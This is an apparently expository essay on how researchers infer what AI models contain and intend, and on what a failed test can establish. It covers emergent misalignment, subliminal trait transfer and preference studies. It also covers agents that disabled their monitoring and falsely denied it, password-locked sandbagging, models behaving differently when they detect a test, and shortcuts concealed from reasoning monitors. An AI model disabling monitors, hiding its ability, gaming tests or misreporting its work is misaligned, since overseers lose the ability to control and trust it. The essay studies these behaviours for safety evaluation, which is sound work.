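Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves well outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same kind in both cases, so the difference probably came from what writing it in each context implied about the writer.

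OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, without giving the model any examples of bad advice to copy.

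To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' activations into features, and compared these before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they tested 1,000 candidates and kept the ten with the strongest effect on malicious answers. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. These results are evidence both that the network represents something and that the representation steers its answers.

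It is less clear that this something is a goal. Pushing the activations towards the toxic persona made the model recommend more crimes but didn't make it get more facts wrong, whereas pushing them towards a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. Different sets of bad advice also led to different mixtures of misconduct. One would expect a more uniform pattern if the model had acquired a single aim, such as harming the user, so the results look more like the traits of a character.

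The broad change was easy to reverse. Thirty-five short training steps on secure code reduced malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same number on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice kept some of the narrow habit behind the change. By the end of the retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found evidence in one model with 14 billion weights that such characters exist before the fine-tuning. He identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations and blocked them while fine-tuning it on bad data. Malicious answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding activity along the identified directions to the original model, without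 fine-tuning, produced malicious answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, blocking these directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have worked partly by stopping the model from learning from that data at all.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's whole range of characters, leaving fewer of them and making them harder to tell apart. If so, what looks like a switch to a darker character is partly a loss of the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

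### Traits passed on through numbers

A model can acquire a trait from training data even when no reader would find the trait there. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a "student" on thousands of these lists. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction, but after training it sometimes named the teacher's animal as its favourite.

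Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the starting point that the teacher and student share. The teacher's fondness amounts to a small change in the model, and under suitable conditions, a student that imitates any of the teacher's output changes in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the activations was enough to pass on the trait, and that removing this direction from the training data prevented the transfer.

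A preference acquired in training can depend heavily on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the training and test conversations both opened with a system prompt introducing the model as Qwen, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When only the test conversations omitted the prompt, the share was 12.9%, so a tester who left it out would have found almost no sign of the preference.

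Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small correction to each weight matrix, now looks too strong. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports it in a smaller model with all the weights trained. The paper even reports it between models that began from different random weights, though such transfers were usually weak. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the animal more readily than every control did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

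Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions, which removed any pattern in their order. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

The student may not have acquired a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies all favour the animal, so a student that names wolves might like them or might just think of them more readily. Tang and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger in questions about preferences than elsewhere, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. A teacher that hates wolves would make a better test. If its students also named the wolf as their favourite, they would have acquired only the idea of a wolf from the teacher, not its attitude to wolves.

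### Whether preferences are consistent

If a model has goals that stay the same, its choices should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x a utility with mean μ and variance σ², and fitted these numbers so that

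P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the gap between two outcomes, measured against the noise, into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the noise gives 84%.

The larger models' choices fitted this formula better. The largest models' preferences were circular (x over y, y over z, z over x) in fewer than 1% of triples, compared with 25% for random choices. Linear probes could predict the utilities from activations, which is evidence that the models represent them, subject to the usual doubts about what a probe detects. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

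The method can hide some effects of wording. Mazeika and colleagues showed the models each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the two. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that other researchers have found that how consistent a model's values seem depends on how one asks, and that the values it states often differ from those its choices reveal.

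Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers a modest improvement to some alternative, it should prefer a large improvement to that alternative at least as often. In head-to-head choices between two versions, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when the researchers compared each version with 30 unrelated statements, every version did at least as well as the next worse one in only 59.5% of cases. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but letting a model reason before it answered usually improved consistency.

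This standard is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, would pass on only about 61% of ladders. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models' choices followed the order of the seven versions to a statistically reliable degree in 77.2% of cases, on average. Their results suggest that models have rough preferences that are unreliable in the details. This is a weaker conclusion than Mazeika and colleagues drew, but it still means the choices are far from random.

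A model's consistent preferences may have little effect on how well it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted preference rankings for seven models that correctly predicted 94% of new choices. They then had the models write essays, grant summaries, accident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply asked to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work.

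A preference that predicts which of two options a model will choose may not affect what the model does when it isn't offered a choice. But the models wrote worse when the prize would fund something plainly harmful than when there was no prize, which suggests that training had given them an aversion that affected their behavior.

### One network, many characters

These results fit a view that some philosophers and researchers have held since the early chatbots. A base model learns to continue text by millions of authors, so its weights hold dispositions to write as many different characters, both good and bad. Further training and the prompt select one of them, usually a helpful assistant. On this view, the goals expressed in a model's output belong to the character and are poor evidence of any goals the network itself has.

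The view explains why a little training can change a model's behavior so much. Picking one character out of a million takes only 20 bits of information, far less than building one from nothing. That may be why a bare score for each answer was enough to produce malicious models, and why a few dozen training steps undid the change. Wang and colleagues found references to playing a "bad boy" in the written reasoning of some of their models. The view would also explain how one network could keep a secret when writing as the assistant and reveal it when writing as the user.

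A critic can reply that a model that always plays the same character in effect has that character's goals. An actor who played Macbeth day and night with a real dagger would be dangerous to people nearby, even if he was only acting. The assistant's goals can predict what a model does, and representations of the assistant's character can steer the model's answers. If the same character also appears in every context, all four claims are true, and it is hard to see what more the model would need to really have the goal.

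This reply seems right about a product whose developer controls the instructions and has tested the range of situations in which people use it. The reply is weaker for a file of weights that anyone can download, because another user can select a different character with a prompt or an afternoon of fine-tuning. One can measure how firmly a character is in place by how much prompting or training it takes to replace it.

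### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which AI agents doing routine programming work weakened systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One later falsely told the user that it had not weakened them. OpenAI thinks the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

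As with the coin at the end of the level, two different goals predict what the agents did: "finish the task, whatever is in the way" and "escape monitoring". The agents' deliberation about the safeguards is evidence that they represented them, but an agent with either goal might have deliberated. The false denial fits concealment better than mere stubbornness. But agents also misreport work they have no reason to hide, so the weight of the denial as evidence depends on how often these agents do that.

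To separate the two goals, a tester would need tasks in which they lead to different actions. In some tasks, weakening the monitor would not help the agent finish. If the agent weakened it anyway, the agent would be hard to describe as over-persistent. In other tasks, the tester would replace the monitor with a harmless component and keep the instructions the same. If agents removed that component just as often, the monitoring probably played no part in their behavior.

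On the many-characters view, long programming jobs may bring out a different character than conversation does, perhaps a contractor who cares only about delivering. That would explain why an agent could discuss oversight sensibly in a chat and disregard it at work. The incidents would be no less serious if this character appeared whenever the agents wrote code. We can't tell from two incidents how often that happens. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

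## What would show that a model lacks something

If OpenAI finishes those tests and its agents pass them all, the company could truthfully report that no agent evaded its monitor during testing. Reporting that the agents have no tendency to evade monitoring would be a much stronger claim. A failed test would be easier to interpret, because a single agent disabling a monitor against instructions would show that its weights can produce that behaviour.

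The same is true of text. Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter* from prompts too short to encode it. That one result showed that the model contains the novel, and later failures to extract it could not change that. When attempts fail, they support the claim that a model lacks something only with respect to the methods tried.

### What a failed search leaves open

If extraction fails, a better prompt may still succeed, as longer prompts did with *Beloved*.

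If a probe fails, the network may still hold the information in a form the probe can't read. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and a statement is true when they have the same sign. Training a linear probe on all four combinations leaves both of its weights at zero, so it gives every statement a 50% chance of being true. A probe that could multiply the two numbers would always be right. A probe can also fail because of the prompt. A model that can give Mia Müller's birthday may compute nothing about it while processing a recipe, so a probe applied to the activations from the recipe couldn't recover the date.

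If a model shows no sign of a trait, it may only be that nobody tested the right conditions. The Qwen model's preference for wolves nearly vanished when researchers tested it without a system prompt. A model may also behave well because something in the prompt indicates a test.

Some claims of absence don't depend on a search. Llama 2 13B can't have memorised a remark that Jalen Brunson made long after its training ended, and Llama 3 70B has too few weights to hold a record of all its training text. These arguments are stronger than a failed search because a better search couldn't overturn them. A developer who filtered a subject out of the training data has a weaker argument of the same kind, and can support it by showing that the model learns the subject no faster than a matched control. This argument is harder to make about goals, because a model can pick up a trait from data that never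 mentions it, as the student models trained on lists of numbers did.

### Three hundred failures

Failed attempts do put a limit on how often something happens. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for malware and gets no working program. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

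A model with a success rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one working program more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so a bound of one in a million requires about 3 million failures.

A rate of 1% may not be low enough. If a chatbot receives 100,000 such requests a day, it could still produce nearly 1,000 working programs a day.

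The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the tester wrote only 30 prompts and ran each ten times. If a prompt that fails once always fails, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent attempts, and the bound is 9.5%.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the tester's. A password-locked model would fail 300 ordinary requests, or 3 million, and still write the program for anyone who typed the password. The bound would be correct for ordinary requests, but an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random and will use one that works as soon as somebody finds it.

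### A clean audit

A clean audit makes a hidden goal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that 10% of models like the one being audited have a hidden goal, and that the audit detects such goals 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the audit misses 25 of them. Those 25 pass along with the 900 models that have no hidden goal, so the probability that a model that passes has a hidden goal is 25/925, or about 2.7%.

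All three inputs are hypothetical, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Models with a hidden goal | Goals the audit finds | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 75% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 75% | 20% |

The share of models with hidden goals is the hardest input to estimate, because counting such models would require a method that reliably finds hidden goals, and that method would make the calculation unnecessary. Developers can estimate how often an audit succeeds by planting goals and seeing how many the auditors find, but the available samples are small. Three of four teams found the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A goal that nobody planted may also be harder to find.

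False alarms make a clean result less reassuring. If the audit also flagged 75% of the innocent models, 25 guilty and 225 innocent ones would pass, so a model that passed would have a 10% chance of being guilty, the same as before the audit.

### The inability argument

Developers who want to release a model sometimes have to argue that it lacks a dangerous ability. They can do this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965.

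*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a language model, built on what it calls an inability argument. The claim is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it attempted to. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper makes no claim that such an argument would be sound. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A model that could cause the harm would succeed at the test tasks.
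2. The testers got the best performance out of the model that anyone could realistically get.
3. The model was not holding back.
4. The model failed the tasks.
5. It therefore can't cause the harm.

Only the fourth step is a test result. The conclusion depends just as much on the first three.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, works through the first premise for cyberattacks. It starts from ways a model might contribute to an attack, derives simpler tasks from them, and specifies the conditions under which testers should set those tasks. Suppose testers worry that a novice could break into a hospital's network with a model's help. They might ask the model to break into a practice network by itself. If it fails, it may still be able to coach a novice who can do the step it couldn't, so the failure doesn't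 rule out the danger.

Testers can also overlook an ability entirely. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model get past a monitor that reads that reasoning. The ability was already in the weights when Google released the model, but nobody knew because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, with a more exploratory approach to misalignment. Google reasonably chose these areas based on what it calls early research, but a danger outside them would be easy to miss.

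The second premise can be wrong because a model may fail at something it can do, for example if the prompt is badly worded or the limit on its reasoning is too low. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that a model was weak at deception on complex tasks, but said that Anthropic lacked "high confidence" in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how the model performed on Anthropic's tests than of the most it could do.

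### Five models, some of them holding back

An experiment led by the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the third premise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) divided researchers into two teams. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which showed that it still had the ability. The other three models, which did not sandbag, could have odd habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives, as long as these didn't affect their scores much.

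The blue team had to work out which of five models were sandbagging. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes, without training the models. It judged only one model correctly, flagging all three that were not sandbagging and missing one of the two that were. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly.

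Five models are too few to measure how good the methods were. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. The reasons for the mistakes are more informative. The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural. The models that weren't sandbagging had odd behaviors that looked suspicious and also triggered the probes.

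For an inability argument, though, detecting sandbagging matters less than knowing what the model can do when it isn't sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, which made it unreliable for telling the two kinds apart. But a developer who only wants to know the most a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart, and can train the model this way before testing it and report that score. If the model still fails, it is less likely to have been sandbagging.

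This remedy requires training on the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't work. As in the earlier experiments on password-locked models, somebody has to supply a correct answer, and locks built deliberately may be easier to open than ones that arise naturally.

### Models that recognise a test

Some evidence suggests that current models behave differently when there are signs that they are being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days'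 work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is typical, a low rate of cheating in an obvious test is weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

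The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also indicated what the benchmark measured. They suggest that a test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is in use, depending on what the prompt implies about the test's purpose. This weakens positive results as well as negative ones. A model that behaves badly in a test is disposed to do so in those conditions, but the conditions may not occur anywhere else.

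OpenAI uses fixed tests for risks it already knows about, and adds monitoring during training and use, simulations of real use, and audits in which people actively look for bad behaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Monitoring real use is the most direct remedy for a model that recognises tests, though by then people are already using the model.

### How developers word the claim

Developers don't all mean the same thing when they say a model is below a danger threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explained at the time that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had the weapons-related abilities those safeguards are meant for, but it hadn't established that the model had them. This is a claim about the evidence, and it implies very little about what the weights contain. The decision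 was still sensible, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than missing ones.

Google's wording is firmer. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes the company as saying that the model had reached the "alert threshold" for cyberattacks but "still does not reach" the critical level. Read literally, this is a claim about the model, not its test scores. The claim is easier to defend because the alert threshold provides a safety margin. If testers somewhat underestimate a model, it should still set off the alert before it reaches the critical level. But the margin protects only against errors smaller than itself, and testers could underestimate a model that successfully sandbags by any amount.

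Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) denies any "significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but then finds that some parts of that research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Without the words "significant" and "end-to-end", the report would be denying any acceleration at all. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also has a subsection on deliberate underperformance, so Google treats the third premise as needing an argument.

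Claims about goals can depend on claims about abilities. In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals, citing an audit and monitoring of the model's use. It addressed the concern that deception could have distorted this evidence partly by arguing that the model had a limited ability to reason subtly about being tested. A model's good behaviour in a test is better evidence of how it behaves elsewhere if it can't tell that it is being tested. The claim about goals is then only as reliable as the claim about abilities, which becomes weaker with each new model that is better at recognising tests.

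### A penalty that removed the evidence

Many monitors look for bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. Developers normally penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. In October 2026 Google reported on a small training run, not part of any released model, that accidentally applied this penalty to the written reasoning too.

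During training, mentions of such shortcuts fell by 61%. According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's report, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% over the same period. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

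Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, discussing it loses half a point, and an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 points on average, an openly discussed shortcut 0.5, and a silent one 1. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more probable, so it favours the silent shortcut. The penalty makes certain words less probable. It would also make the shortcut less probable if the model couldn't take one without writing those words, but the 11.2% shows that it already could.

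Removing a sign of a disposition therefore needn't remove the disposition, just as packing a glass doesn't make it less fragile. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because training that rewards passing tests can encourage them without it.

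Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, which is no more than the tests can support.

A model's failure to mention a shortcut in its reasoning is weak evidence that it didn't take one, even if no one trained it to stay silent. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in its reasoning in only 25% of the cases where it used them. To show that a model has lost the habit of taking shortcuts, a developer would have to examine the solutions themselves, on tasks unlike those used in training, and then measure how much further training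 it takes to bring the habit back.

### Who has to prove it

Absence is much harder to prove than presence, so the outcome of a dispute can depend on who has the burden of proof. In the Munich case, GEMA had to prove presence, while privacy law requires a developer who claims a model is anonymous to prove that the risk of extraction is insignificant.

In safety, the burden of proof is mostly on the developer. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls it essential for developers to provide assurances, and ConductAtlas reports that Google's own rules forbid a broad release until an internal body has approved a documented safety case, so the company judges its own case. An outside evaluator needs only one counterexample to refute the case, but may lack the access to find it. Some access is now becoming available. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published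 in November 2026, sets out the terms of a six-week pilot in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading.

The same evidence can thus lead to opposite results. Suppose someone tries 300 times each to get a song, a private telephone number and a plan for a cyberattack out of a model, and always fails. The songwriter loses for lack of evidence. The developer who claims that the model is anonymous also fails, because 300 failures don't rule out a success rate of about 1% per attempt, which matters when anybody can ask 1,000 times. For the cyberattack, the failures support the developer only if the premises about coverage, elicitation and holding back are also true.

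There are good reasons for placing the burden differently. A songwriter knows which songs to look for and can test a chatbot herself, but someone whose phone number was on a web page may never learn that the model exists. The victims of a cyberattack can't test the model in advance, and a lawsuit afterwards may not repair the damage.

A developer can never completely finish showing that a model lacks an ability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Maintaining one is difficult for weights that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them when somebody discovers a better way to elicit an ability. Any claim of absence should therefore state which methods the testers used, how many attempts they made and under what conditions. The table gives the strongest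 claim that each kind of result can support.

| Criterion | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The weights contain the item, if the prompt, chance and general rules can't explain the match | People are unlikely to get the item with the methods and number of attempts tested |
| Probing | This kind of probe can read the property from the activations; claims about the weights or about use need further controls | This kind of probe can't read the property on these prompts; another probe or prompt might |
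| Behaviour | The model has the disposition in the conditions tested | The behaviour is rare in those conditions, and elsewhere only if the model doesn't treat tests differently |
| Relearning, compared with a matched control | Faster relearning is evidence that something remains in the weights | Little remains that this kind of training can bring back |
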